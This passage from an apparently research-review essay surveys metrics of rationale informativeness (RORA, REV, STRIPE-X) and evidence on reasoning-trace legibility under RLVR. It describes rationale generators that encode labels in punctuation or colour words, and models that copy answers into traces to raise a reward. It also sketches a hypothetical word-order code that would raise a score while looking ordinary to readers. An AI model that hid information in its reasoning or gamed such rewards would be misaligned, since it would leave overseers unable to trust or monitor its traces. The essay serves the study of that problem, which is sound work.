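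2. Rewrite those words. The researchers blank out the flagged words and train a T5 model to restore them from the answer, the question and the rest of the rationale. They then have it fill in the blanks once as if the answer were True and once as if it were False. "The answer is True" becomes "The answer is False" in the second version. If the first step flagged "horses" by mistake, the model will usually put "horses" back both times, since the question makes it the obvious word. Flagging too many words therefore does little harm.

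3. Train the reader on both versions. Each question keeps its correct answer whichever version of the rationale accompanies it. In the True version, every rationale of the bare-answer kind says True, including those for questions whose answer is False, so the word no longer helps.

4. Subtract the input-only baseline. A second reader, $\Theta$, trains on questions alone. The score is the average of $\log p_\Phi(y \mid x, z) - \log p_\Theta(y \mid x)$ over test questions with their original, unedited rationales, where $\Phi$ is the reader from step 3.

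The training in step 3 uses invariant risk minimisation, a method for finding patterns that hold across several versions of a dataset. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\Phi) = \sum_{e}\Big(\mathcal{L}^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\,\mathcal{L}^e(w \cdot \Phi)\big\rVert^2\Big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}^e$ is the ordinary prediction loss on version $e$ and $w$ scales the reader's outputs up or down. If rescaling would improve the predictions on one version, the gradient is not zero and the reader pays a penalty. The penalty pushes it towards features that are equally useful in both versions.

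Simply deleting the flagged words can still leak the answer. In "Chuck Norris does [blank] ride horses", the grammar suggests that the missing word is "not", and in pilot experiments, readers picked up clues of this sort. Training a reader on both the original and blanked versions doesn't help either, because the optimal strategy is to use the leak when it is present and the facts when it isn't.

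The scores on StrategyQA were:

| Measure | Facts | Facts and answer | Vacuous rationale | Answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RQ | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| Conditional $\mathcal{V}$-information, unadjusted | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA, T5-Base reader | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
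| RORA, DeBERTa reader | 0.381 | 0.348 | 0.026 | 0.024 |

RORA is the only measure in the table that ranks the texts correctly. Compared with the unadjusted score, it barely changes the score of the facts and lowers the score of the bare answer by about 94%. The bare answer should score zero, but with T5-Base it still scores a third as high as the facts. With DeBERTa, a stronger pretrained model, it scores about 6% as high. DeBERTa also more than triples the score of the facts, so RORA scores computed with different models aren't comparable.

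RORA's scores also depend on its settings. With the DeBERTa reader, vacuous rationales still scored above zero when the threshold for flagging words was 0.1, but about zero when it was 0.01. Setting $\lambda$ above 100 made the reader unlearn too much, and scores for all the texts fell towards zero. RORA was stable over a fairly wide range in between. But the researchers had built the leaks themselves and knew which texts should score highest. Someone scoring an unfamiliar set of traces could not check the settings this way.

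### Ratings of model-written rationales

*RORA* also tests rationales from GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Flan-T5 Large, all now several generations old. Each model received each question with its correct answer and wrote a justification. Three crowd workers rated each justification on a scale from −1 (doesn't support the answer) to 3 (adds enough new information to justify the answer).

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B | Flan-T5 Large |
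|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 2.69 | 2.32 | 1.16 | 0.39 |
| RORA, T5-Base reader | 0.283 | 0.253 | 0.100 | 0.061 |
| Unadjusted information | 0.501 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.102 |
| RQ | 0.316 | 0.311 | 0.121 | 0.071 |
| LAS | 0.161 | 0.215 | 0.084 | 0.027 |
| REV | −0.066 | −0.083 | −0.035 | −0.013 |

RORA's ranking of the models matches the human ranking, while REV's nearly reverses it. But RQ and the unadjusted score also match the human ranking, so RORA's match is no evidence that the leakage adjustment helps. The adjustment lowered each model's unadjusted score by 35% to 44%, and these reductions were too similar to change the order. The adjustment would matter more if one model leaked much more than the others.

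Telling good rationales from bad ones individually is a harder test. RORA's scores had a correlation of 0.36 with human ratings of single rationales, against 0.05 for REV. That is a clear improvement, but a correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation in ratings. *RORA* doesn't report this correlation for the unadjusted score, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from handling leakage and how much from replacing REV's odd baseline.

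### False premises and wrong answers

Neither REV nor RORA checks whether a rationale is true. The human ratings can't show this problem, because raters had instructions to ignore factual errors. One StrategyQA question is whether the Great Wall of China could connect two baseball teams, the Los Angeles Dodgers and the Chicago White Sox. GPT-4's rationale gives the wall's length as 1,948 km, lists where the teams play and concludes that the answer is yes. Los Angeles and Chicago are about 2,800 km apart, so a wall of that length wouldn't reach. RORA's reader should learn to ignore the concluding "yes", but the method wouldn't detect the wrong length or the bad inference from it.

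To check REV, Chen and colleagues scored sentences that contained the right answer but didn't explain it, taken from a database of general statements. These sentences averaged 0.26, against 1.14 for human explanations of the same questions, so REV usually gives explanations higher scores. But for a question about where to put a car near your house, "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43, almost as high as the human explanation (0.48), which correctly describes a driveway as a place near the house where a car can go.

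REV can also be high when the reasoning makes a good case for a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues tested reasoning that two early language models, GPT-3 and LaMDA, wrote before answering CommonsenseQA questions, and they calculated REV using the models' own answers. Of their experiments, this one is the closest to a modern reasoning trace. GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA 59%, but LaMDA's average REV score was slightly higher, at 0.99 compared with 0.92. Each model's scores were also similar for right and wrong answers.

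Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation, which it is if the score is meant to measure good reasoning, but it is desirable if the aim is to learn what the model answered.

### The same quantity in work on reasoning traces

Later researchers still measure a drop in uncertainty, often without RORA's adjustment. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) subtracts the uncertainty about the correct answer after each step from the uncertainty before it. This can show where in a trace the answer becomes predictable. But a step that only announces the answer would presumably also produce a large drop.

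In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) use a form of trace-alone test. They call a trace sufficient if a separate reader who sees only the trace has little uncertainty about the model's answer. They compared Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B on science questions where adding a hint had changed the model's answer. According to four judge models, Qwen's traces acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek's 54.3%. Qwen's traces also left the reader less uncertain, as the researchers had predicted. However, this is only one comparison between two models, and a trace that only states the answer, such as "It is 39", would also count as highly sufficient. The researchers acknowledge that a model may not have relied on a sufficient trace, and they test for reliance separately.

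*Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses nearly the same quantity but treats a high value as a warning. It concerns models that receive an answer and then write reasoning that leads to it. The score is the share of the original surprise at the answer that the trace removes. If the surprise is 2 bits per token without the trace and 0.2 with it, the score is 0.9. The paper says that valid reasoning should have some predictive power, but that a trace with a disproportionately high score may be carrying the answer in another form. However, a complete and honest derivation, like the working for the pen question, would also score very high.

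Separating the two still requires finding the leaks. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) builds a different detector for each kind of question. On hand-labelled sentences, the detectors had F1 scores from 0.70 to 0.82. F1 accounts for both missed leaks and false alarms, and a perfect detector would score 1.

### Writing for the score

Some developers already use measures like this as training rewards. RLPR, for example, averages the probabilities that a model assigns to the words of a reference answer after writing a trace. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), RLPR then subtracts a score computed without the trace, much like an input-only baseline.

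Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, tested whether such a reward leads a model to copy its answer into the trace. Their reward compares the probability of an output given its own trace with the average probability given a group of traces for the same question. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on science questions for 500 steps. With an ordinary prompt, 3.8% of traces contained two or more copies of the answer. The share rose to 55.1% when the prompt said that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. It was 26.0% when the prompt described the reward's formula and how to exploit it.

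Anwar and colleagues are fairly reassured by this. Copying earns no extra reward when the other traces in the group make the same answer just as predictable, and the estimated information rose only from 0.051 to 0.064 in the run with the most copying. A judge model found deliberate attempts to exploit the reward in about 1% of traces, but it checked only for intent, and a model can learn to repeat its answer without writing about why. The prompt describing the formula does not explain the copying by itself, since a model trained with that prompt but only on correct answers repeated its answer in 2.0% of traces. The prompt that led to copying in 55.1% of traces had no such control.

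RORA would probably catch plain copying, at least when the answer is True or False. The experiments above used a different reward, so we can only infer what would happen if a developer trained a model to raise its RORA score. The model would gain from any clue that RORA's reader, T5, could learn and FastText could not. For instance, it might mention Chuck Norris before horses when the answer is yes and horses before Chuck Norris when the answer is no, and do the same with the two main nouns of every other question. Each noun would then appear equally often with either answer, so FastText would have no word to flag. T5 sees the question and the order of the words, and could plausibly learn the rule from a few thousand examples. If it did, the score would go up, while the traces would look like ordinary sentences to a person reading them.

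Retraining the detector as the model changed would catch some of these codes, but a much stronger detector would also flag real reasoning. RORA treats whatever a weak model can exploit as a leak and whatever only the stronger reader can use as reasoning. A detector as capable as the reader could work out 39 from "48 less 9" and would flag that step as a leak.

RORA is also hard to use in practice during training. Step 2 needs a short list of possible answers to write a version of the rationale for each. This is easy for True and False and manageable for five choices, though the researchers had to replace FastText with a different detector for ECQA. But the answer to the pen question could be any number, and the answer to a programming task could be any program. RORA also trains its detector, rewriter and reader on labelled examples of the kind of rationale it is scoring. If a model's traces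 drifted during training, a developer would have to retrain all three on new labelled examples at each stage or rely on a reader trained on the model's older way of writing.

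## Rationale selectors that encode the label in meaningless words

A code based on whether Chuck Norris or the horse comes first is hypothetical, but researchers have seen simpler codes emerge in models that explain their outputs by selecting words from the input. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced this select-then-predict design. A generator processes the whole text and selects a few words as the rationale, then a predictor produces the answer from those words alone.

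They tested it mainly on online beer reviews, which rate a beer's look, smell and palate separately. Nobody tells the generator which words are good reasons for a rating. Instead, the two networks train together to reduce a single cost. Let $m_t$ be 1 if the generator selects word $t$ and 0 if not, let $z$ be the selected text, and let $f(z)$ be the predictor's estimate of the rating $y$. The cost is

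$$\big(f(z) - y\big)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t m_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |m_t - m_{t-1}|$$

The first term favours accurate predictions, the second favours short rationales, and the third favours phrases over scattered words. The method is called cooperative rationalisation because both networks are trained to make the prediction right.

In early results, 96% of the words selected to explain ratings of a beer's look came from sentences that people had marked as describing its look. Although the predictor receives only the selected words, the other words can still affect its output indirectly. The generator receives every word, and the predictor can learn from which words the generator selects as well as from what they mean.

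### How a comma can come to mean "negative"

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, describe a code in which the rationale is a comma for one class and a full stop for the other. Suppose that reviews are either positive or negative, and that nearly all of them contain both marks. The code could develop like this:

1. Early in training, the generator selects words more or less at random. By chance, it picks commas slightly more often from negative reviews.
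2. The predictor picks up this pattern and begins to answer "negative" when it sees a comma.
3. The generator can now reduce the cost by selecting a comma whenever the full review looks negative, and a full stop whenever it looks positive.
4. This makes the pattern more reliable, so the predictor depends on it more, until every rationale is a single punctuation mark.

The result is accurate and also incurs little penalty, because a single mark is very short and has no gaps. The generator classifies the review, and the predictor only decodes the label from the mark. Their joint accuracy can therefore be as high as the generator's accuracy on the full text, even though an outsider learns nothing from the rationale.

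Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, make this precise. Let $v$ be a set of positions in the text, $x_v = a$ the fact that the words $a$ occupy them, and $E_v = 1$ the fact that the generator selected exactly those positions. A rationale encodes the label if, for some selections that really occur,

$$P(y \mid x_v = a, E_v = 1) \neq P(y \mid x_v = a)$$

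Suppose half of all reviews are negative, and the generator selects a comma almost only when the review is negative. The chance that a review is negative given that its comma was selected is then close to 1, and the jointly trained predictor's accuracy reflects this. A reader who doesn't know this code can rely only on the chance that a review containing a comma is negative, which is about one half.

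### Colour words in beer reviews

In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) named this failure degeneration and looked for it in Lei and colleagues' design. They used only the sentences about a beer's appearance and turned the ratings into positive and negative labels. They also penalised rationales with more than three separate pieces or more than 20% of the words. A predictor given the full text was right 82.3% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the select-then-predict pair.

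The generator tended to select colour words. One positive review praised a beer's "huge tan" head of foam and the "thick lacing" it left on the glass, but the rationale was "dark-brown/black color". Most appearance reviews begin with the colour, so the generator nearly always has a colour word available. Yu and colleagues infer that it used some colours to signal a positive label and others to signal a negative one. They think accuracy was lower because this code did not carry over to new reviews.

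This is probably right, but colours are a less clear-cut case than commas. Drinkers may prefer the look of dark beers, in which case "dark-brown" is weak evidence and not just a signal. The generator can also select only words that appear in the review, and a review of a stout is unlikely to contain "yellow". Colour words would have scored very well on the 2016 measure, which depended only on whether the selected words came from sentences about the beer's look.

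A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Yu and colleagues built a label-aware generator, which predicts the label from the full text and then uses that prediction to select words. They also measured how well a predictor could do with only the words left out of the rationale. Rationales averaged eight words, and a predictor with the full text reached 87.1%.

| Generator | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from unselected words |
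|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Original design | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Label-aware | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Label-aware, with a penalty for leaving evidence behind | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The label-aware generator's rationales support almost the same accuracy as the full text. But the words it leaves out are nearly as informative, and more informative than the words a random selection leaves out. The generator seems to have left out most of the real evidence and passed on the label in some other way, since it already has an answer and only needs to transmit it.

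### What the remedies block

The penalty in the last row comes from a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the unselected words. If $\mathcal{L}_p$ is the ordinary predictor's loss and $\mathcal{L}_c$ the complement predictor's, the generator pays

$$\max(\mathcal{L}_p - \mathcal{L}_c + h,\ 0)$$

so it does best when the complement predictor is worse by at least a margin $h$. This blocks the comma code, because the complement predictor could still read a phrase like "pretty gross" in the rest of the review. In the colour experiment, it raised accuracy from 76.4% to 80.4%, and the rationale for the dark beer became "huge tan" and "thick lacing".

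A complement predictor can't block a code when the unselected inputs carry no information about the label. Puli and colleagues give an example with three yes-or-no inputs, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each set by a coin toss. The label matches $a$ 90% of the time when $c$ is yes, and matches $b$ 90% of the time when $c$ is no. A generator can look at $c$ and select only $a$ when it is yes or only $b$ when it is no, so the rationale always omits $c$ even though the label depends on it. The two remaining inputs carry no information about the label, so the complement predictor fails, as it should. But someone who knows only the value of $a$ can predict the label correctly 70% of the time, while the trained predictor is correct 90% of the time, because the choice of $a$ reveals the value of $c$.

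Chang and colleagues use rival generators instead. For the positive class, one generator selects words from positive reviews. Another is trained to select words from negative reviews that a discriminator can't tell apart from the first generator's selections. The first generator therefore does better with words that are hard to find in negative reviews than with full stops, which its rival can select just as easily. This blocks any signal that is equally available in both classes. The proof assumes that words occur independently within each class and that the generator selects each one independently, so it doesn't cover codes based on word order.

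*FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) has the generator and predictor share an encoder, the part of the network that turns words into internal representations. The encoder must process full reviews for the generator, and in these a comma carries no information about the label. It should therefore learn to give meaningless selections the same representation, so the predictor cannot tell a comma from a full stop. This argument holds exactly only if training reaches the best possible solution. Liu and colleagues also found that the original design chose its best rationales when the predictor learned at about a fifth of the generator's rate. This fits the account above, in which the predictor comes to rely on accidental patterns too early.

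A cruder approach bans some of the words a code might use. *The Explanation Game* (2020) forbids stopwords (very common words such as "the") and restricts how often the explainer sees the classifier's prediction during training. Even with stopwords banned, a code could still use other words, such as the names of colours.

### Correlations that selection adds to clean data

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem can arise even in a dataset where punctuation has no connection with the label. The predictor learns from pairs of selected text and label, and the generator's choices can create a correlation in those pairs that the original reviews don't have.

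To show this, they removed accuracy from the generator's objective, so it selected about 10% of each review effectively at random. A predictor trained on these fragments still reached about 95% accuracy on its training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, which suggests they contained little real evidence.

The first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it had probably memorised accidental patterns. The second had never trained on fragments, so 58% may understate the evidence in them. The experiment shows how readily a predictor learns from meaningless selections. The generator received no feedback from the predictor, so the experiment can't show a code forming.

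Their second test is more convincing. They trained an attacker to select words from a review that would make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, for example, the attacker can select one from a negative review. The attacks usually worked against the original design. When they also trained the predictor to give both labels equal probability on whatever the attacker selected, the attack success rate fell to around 50%.

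This training also brought the rationales closer to the words that people highlighted. For hotel reviews about service, the F1 score for this overlap rose from 33.5 to 47.1, while the predictor's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 97.0%. The system with the worse rationales was therefore slightly more accurate, so accuracy alone would have been a poor basis for choosing between the two.

### What a fresh reader reveals

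A more direct test is to give the rationale to a reader that wasn't trained with the generator. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) propose such a reader, EVAL-X, which learns to predict labels from inputs in which each feature is hidden with probability one half. Because the features are hidden at random, EVAL-X can't learn to infer the label from which features were selected.

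They tested it on images of handwritten digits, each made of 784 pixels. An existing method called L2X, which trains its selector and predictor together, selected a single pixel from each image. From that pixel, L2X's own predictor identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time, while EVAL-X was correct 11.4% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing. L2X's predictor was using the pixel's position to identify the digit.

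Jethani and colleagues also built REAL-X, whose predictor trains on random selections from the start, so the selector has to choose pixels that are informative in themselves. On its selections, its own predictor scored 93.8% and EVAL-X scored 86.7%. Two radiologists ranked four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays and put REAL-X first almost every time. However, REAL-X can still produce codes. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one patch of an image in a task like the $a$, $b$ and $c$ example, it learned to leave out the part that determined which patch mattered.

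A newly trained reader can still learn a code if its training data come from the generator. Jethani and colleagues raise this objection to ROAR, an evaluation method that removes the features an explanation marks as important and retrains a model on the rest. The retrained model can learn the code from the pattern of gaps. A few dozen labelled rationales would probably be enough to learn the comma code. LAS trains its T5 reader on the target model's own explanations, so that reader would learn the code too. It would then class every item as leaking, which would leave LAS undefined. RORA's word detector should flag both marks.

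A reader needs more examples or more context to learn other codes. Yu and colleagues imagine a generator that selects the first word of a text for one label and the last word for the other. A reader could learn this rule easily if it saw the full text beside the rationale, but less easily if it saw only the selected word. To learn a code that assigned a label to each of several hundred ordinary words, a reader would need enough training examples to cover most of them.

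The same distinction applies to reasoning traces. In RLVR, one network writes the trace and then reads it to produce the answer, and the reward trains both abilities together. The model's accuracy after reading its own trace is therefore like that of a jointly trained predictor, and doesn't show that anyone else could follow the trace. The pressure towards a code may be weaker than it is for a selector, because the model still has the question when it answers and began with ordinary language. But the model isn't limited to words from the input, as a selector is.

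### Codes that a fresh reader accepts

Some selections can mislead even a reader that has never seen the generator's output, such as EVAL-X. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) took a classifier's predicted label for a film review and selected the words most typical of reviews with that label. They used no information about how the classifier had reached its decision. EVAL-X's accuracy was 83.7% with 10 words per review and 92.4% with 100, nearly matching the classifier's 92.5%.

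These words mean something to an outsider, but they may not be the ones that determined the label. Puli and colleagues give the example of a review that calls the writer's day "terrible" and the film "not great". A generator could classify the review as negative based on "not great", then select "terrible" because it is the stronger signal. A fresh reader would then predict the label correctly from a word that has nothing to do with the film.

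Hsia and colleagues also point out that anyone with access to the reader can search each review for a single word that makes the reader output the desired label. This weakness matters when developers use a frozen reader as a reward.

To catch codes that EVAL-X accepts, Puli and colleagues subtract a penalty from its score:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[I(E_v; y \mid x_v = a)\big]$$

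The term $I$ is mutual information, which here measures how much the choice of words reveals about the label beyond what the words themselves reveal. It is zero for a rationale that doesn't encode the label in that choice. With a large enough weight $\alpha$, any rationale that encodes the label scores below any that doesn't, though in practice the researchers must estimate the penalty with trained models.

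They used the score to test Llama 3, a general-purpose language model that had not trained with any predictor for this task. Each review gave one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film, and some ended with an instruction to reverse the two. Llama 3 had to judge the film and select every word it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the right adjective but left out the closing sentence that determined which adjective applied. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the −0.69 a reader would get by giving both labels even odds. A person shown only the word "resplendent" would correctly guess that the review was positive, without learning that the word had described the writer's day.

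## Small models trained on answers alone, read by other models

Sullivan and Koller tested reasoning traces in much the same way as the fresh-reader tests for selectors. They trained 30 small language models, half by RLVR and half on human-written solutions, then asked other models to guess the answers from unfinished traces. They also proved three theorems about drift. They conclude that developers who want to keep advancing the frontier with RLVR will have to accept more and more drift, which would make traces harder to monitor. The experiment somewhat supports the idea that RLVR makes traces harder to follow. The theorems give less support than they seem to, mainly because of how the paper defines drift.

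### Drift as distance from human writing

The definition compares a model with people who write out their working for the same questions. Let $P^{HL}(z, y \mid x)$ be the probability that human language, given question $x$, continues with trace $z$ and answer $y$, and let $\pi(z, y \mid x)$ be the model's probability for the same text. Language drift is

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{z,y} P^{HL}(z, y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{P^{HL}(z, y \mid x)}{\pi(z, y \mid x)}\right]$$

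where the expectation runs over questions people might ask. The sum in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution stands in for another. It is zero if the model writes every text exactly as often as people do, and it grows when the model rarely writes something that people often write. Nobody can calculate it here, because nobody knows $P^{HL}$. The theorems only need $P^{HL}$ to be fixed.

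Since the average runs over human text, this measure is much more sensitive to what a model has stopped writing than to what it has started writing. Suppose a model writes like people half the time and produces random characters the other half. Each human text is then about half as probable as before, so the drift is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. A model that always writes the same clear textbook solution to a given question has infinite drift, because it never writes the other solutions a person might give. The reverse KL divergence, which averages over the model's own text, would count the random characters much more heavily. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) associates that direction with reinforcement learning.

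A related measure, divergence from the starting model, can increase while the reasoning stays readable. In some runs, *exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* rewarded models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters for this divergence. The models often solved the problem in plain language and then added a long tail of repeated punctuation or other junk. The tail was an easy way to diverge, and a reader can ignore it.

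### Unlimited drift under RLVR, limited drift under supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate a dataset of questions, traces and answers. The loss is cross-entropy, the average negative log probability the model gives to the text in the dataset. Sullivan and Koller represent an SFT run as any sequence of models in which this loss never rises, and an RLVR run as any sequence in which the expected reward never falls. They assume that texts have a maximum length and that people, datasets and models all give every possible text a nonzero probability.

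They prove that, under RLVR, drift has no upper limit, whatever model the training starts from. For each question, they choose the trace that people are least likely to write, and imagine a model that always writes this trace followed by the right answer. Raising this model's share in a mix with the starting model never lowers the reward. As its share approaches 100%, the probability of every other trace approaches zero, and drift goes to infinity.

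The proof would work just as well with the most ordinary trace in place of the strangest one, because concentrating probability on any single trace drives the probability of the others to zero. "Unlimited drift" therefore covers a model that has settled on one good explanation as well as a model that has invented a private language. The proof also constructs its sequence of models by hand, so it shows that RLVR permits such a path, but not that training would take it.

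For SFT, there is a finite limit. The key step is to split the log ratio in the definition in two, with $D$ for the distribution behind the dataset:

$$\ln\frac{P^{HL}}{\pi} = \ln\frac{P^{HL}}{D} + \ln\frac{D}{\pi}$$

The average of the first part is the distance from human writing to the dataset, which training can't change. The second part concerns the distance from the dataset to the model, and its average over the dataset can't rise above its starting value because the loss never rises. The proof then converts this into an average over human text, using the largest ratio of any text's probability in human writing to its probability in the dataset.

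That ratio could be enormous, so the limit is probably useless as a guarantee for any real model. A dataset of gibberish would also have a finite limit. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that an SFT run may drift further in practice than an RLVR run on the same task. The contrast still reflects a real difference, because SFT scores every word of the trace while answer-only RLVR scores only the answer.

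Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the original model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that among the many solutions to a new task, it favours those with a small KL divergence from that model, while SFT can end up arbitrarily far away. This is consistent with the theorems, which concern the greatest possible distance from human writing. Sullivan and Koller use the finding to predict when drift will occur. If the original model can already do the task, training only needs to make the right behaviour more common, which they call behaviour sharpening, and the language should hardly change. If the task requires new behaviour, they expect new language to appear as a side effect.

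### Does a higher reward require unreadable traces?

The paper's pessimism about monitoring is based on its third theorem, which is that for any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher expected reward. The proof begins with a model that never errs, whose drift is infinite because people sometimes give wrong answers. Mixing a little of this model into the best model within some drift limit raises the expected reward. Since no model within the limit can have a higher reward than the best one, the mixture must lie outside it.

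This argument holds whatever the perfect model writes before it answers. Suppose that people solve the pen question with sound traces but miscopy the final answer one time in ten, writing 57 instead of 39. A model that writes the same traces but miscopies one time in a thousand has a drift of 0.37. If it miscopies one time in a million, its drift is 1.06, more than that of the model that writes random characters half the time. Yet its traces are as readable as people's, and its answers follow from them more reliably.

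Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They accept that all the required drift can come from the answers, with no change in how often the model writes each trace, but they still count this as language drift. They imagine a task that people usually fail, so that human text on it is mostly wrong traces followed by wrong answers. They argue that a model that kept writing those traces but gave right answers would be using the words in a new sense, since the old sense leads to the wrong answer.

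That is correct for a model that keeps writing the wrong traces, but a model could instead write the traces of the few people who succeed. Suppose one person in 100 solves the problem, with a sound derivation. A model that imitates these people 99% of the time, and people in general the other 1%, will be right about 99% of the time. Its drift is about 4.5, even though a person might have written any of its traces and would have meant the same thing by them. Reward and drift have both risen a great deal, and the traces are still as readable as before.

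This reply assumes that a readable derivation exists and that the model can find it. For some very hard tasks, people may be unable to follow the only successful reasoning a model can find. The theorem doesn't address this empirical possibility. Sullivan and Koller also point out that they haven't shown how much drift a useful level of reward requires, and they report no experiment on the theorem. They cite Guo and colleagues' experience with DeepSeek-R1, where a penalty for mixing languages made traces easier to read but lowered performance. In a footnote, however, they doubt whether language mixing counts as drift, since bilingual people do it too.

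### Thirty training runs on school arithmetic

The experiment used three base models, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. The task was GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems with human-written solutions. Large models solve these problems easily, but the Llama and Gemma models could hardly solve them, so the problems could stand in for the hard, unfamiliar tasks on which frontier models train.

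Sullivan and Koller tuned the settings for each model and method, then repeated the best configuration with five random seeds. For RLVR they used the algorithm from *DAPO* (2025), which omits the usual penalty for diverging from the starting model, so nothing in the reward kept the models to their original way of writing. DAPO's developers considered the penalty unnecessary because long-reasoning models move far from their starting point anyway.

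After answering a question, the base models often invented another and answered that too. The training reward depended on the last answer in the text, so a base model could answer the original question correctly and still score zero. The first-answer column below counts only responses with more than one answer, so the two base columns can be added together.

| Model | Base, first answer right | Base, last answer right | After RLVR | After SFT |
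|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6% | 2% | 23% ± 4 | 32% ± 2 |
| Gemma | 2% | 1% | 12% ± 1 | 24% ± 2 |
| Qwen | 41% | 20% | 79% ± 1 | 63% ± 2 |

Adding the two base columns gives Qwen an accuracy of about 61% before training, but only the 20% for last answers would have earned a reward. RLVR raised that 20% to 79%, and learning to stop could account for about two-thirds of the gain. Llama went from 8% to 23% and Gemma from 3% to 12%, so most of their gains had to be new. If unfamiliar tasks cause drift, Llama and Gemma should drift under RLVR and Qwen should not.

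### What outside readers and sibling models could predict

To measure legibility, the researchers cut each trace at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length. They gave the text up to each cut, without the question, to three small instruction-trained models: Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct. They told the models that the text was unfinished working for a maths problem and asked for the number it was leading to. The design adapts earlier prefix tests, including the one in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*.

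They scored the guesses by agreement with the target model. If $z_i^{(p)}$ is the first fraction $p$ of trace $z_i$, and $g(z_i^{(p)})$ is the answer a reader guesses from it, legibility at that point is

$$L(p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[g(z_i^{(p)}) = \hat{y}_i\big]$$

averaged over the three readers. Plotting $L(p)$ for the RLVR traces minus $L(p)$ for the SFT traces gives a curve, and the paper summarises each curve by the area under it. Negative areas mean that the RLVR traces were harder to predict from.

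The trained models differed in accuracy, which might affect legibility, so the researchers repeated the comparison with checkpoints (saved versions of the models) matched as closely as possible on held-out accuracy. For Llama and Gemma, they picked an SFT checkpoint that did about as well as the RLVR model, and for Qwen they matched an RLVR checkpoint to the SFT model.

In a further test, called self-legibility, the readers were the four other runs of the target's base model with the same training method.

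| Readers and checkpoints | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside readers, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Outside readers, matched accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Siblings, best checkpoints | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| Siblings, matched accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

The outside readers' results fit the prediction, and matching accuracy hardly changes them. Their size is harder to judge because the paper doesn't give the horizontal scale of the areas. Llama's −0.24 is an average gap of about 27 percentage points if neighbouring cuts are 0.1 apart, but under 3 points if they are 1 apart. The smaller figure seems much more likely, because on the 0.1 scale Qwen's 0.56 would be an average gap of 62 points, even counting the cuts where the reader has seen little or none of the trace.

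The comparison is also only between RLVR and SFT, and the base models' traces were not read. SFT trained its models to write like the human solutions in the dataset, so the gap might come from SFT making traces plainer as well as from RLVR making them stranger. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that, in other models, training on correctness alone lowered legibility by 2.1 points relative to the model before training, according to an AI judge. The drop is small, but it is in the direction expected if RLVR makes traces stranger.

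The evidence on the role of unfamiliar tasks comes from two models that drifted and one, Qwen, that didn't. Qwen differed from the others in size, pretraining and final accuracy, and any of these could explain why it didn't drift. Gemma drifted less than Llama, though it began with less ability at the task. Sullivan and Koller suggest that Gemma changed less because it rarely earned a reward, which is plausible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

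They infer from the sibling results that each RLVR run of Llama and Gemma developed its own way of writing. If this were true of large models, a developer couldn't count on one model to monitor another with the same training. But there are simpler explanations. SFT siblings all learned from the same human solutions, so they should find each other's style familiar, while RLVR siblings had only the two worked examples in the prompt as a shared guide to style. Outside readers also had trouble with the RLVR traces, so siblings may have done badly because the traces were hard for any reader.

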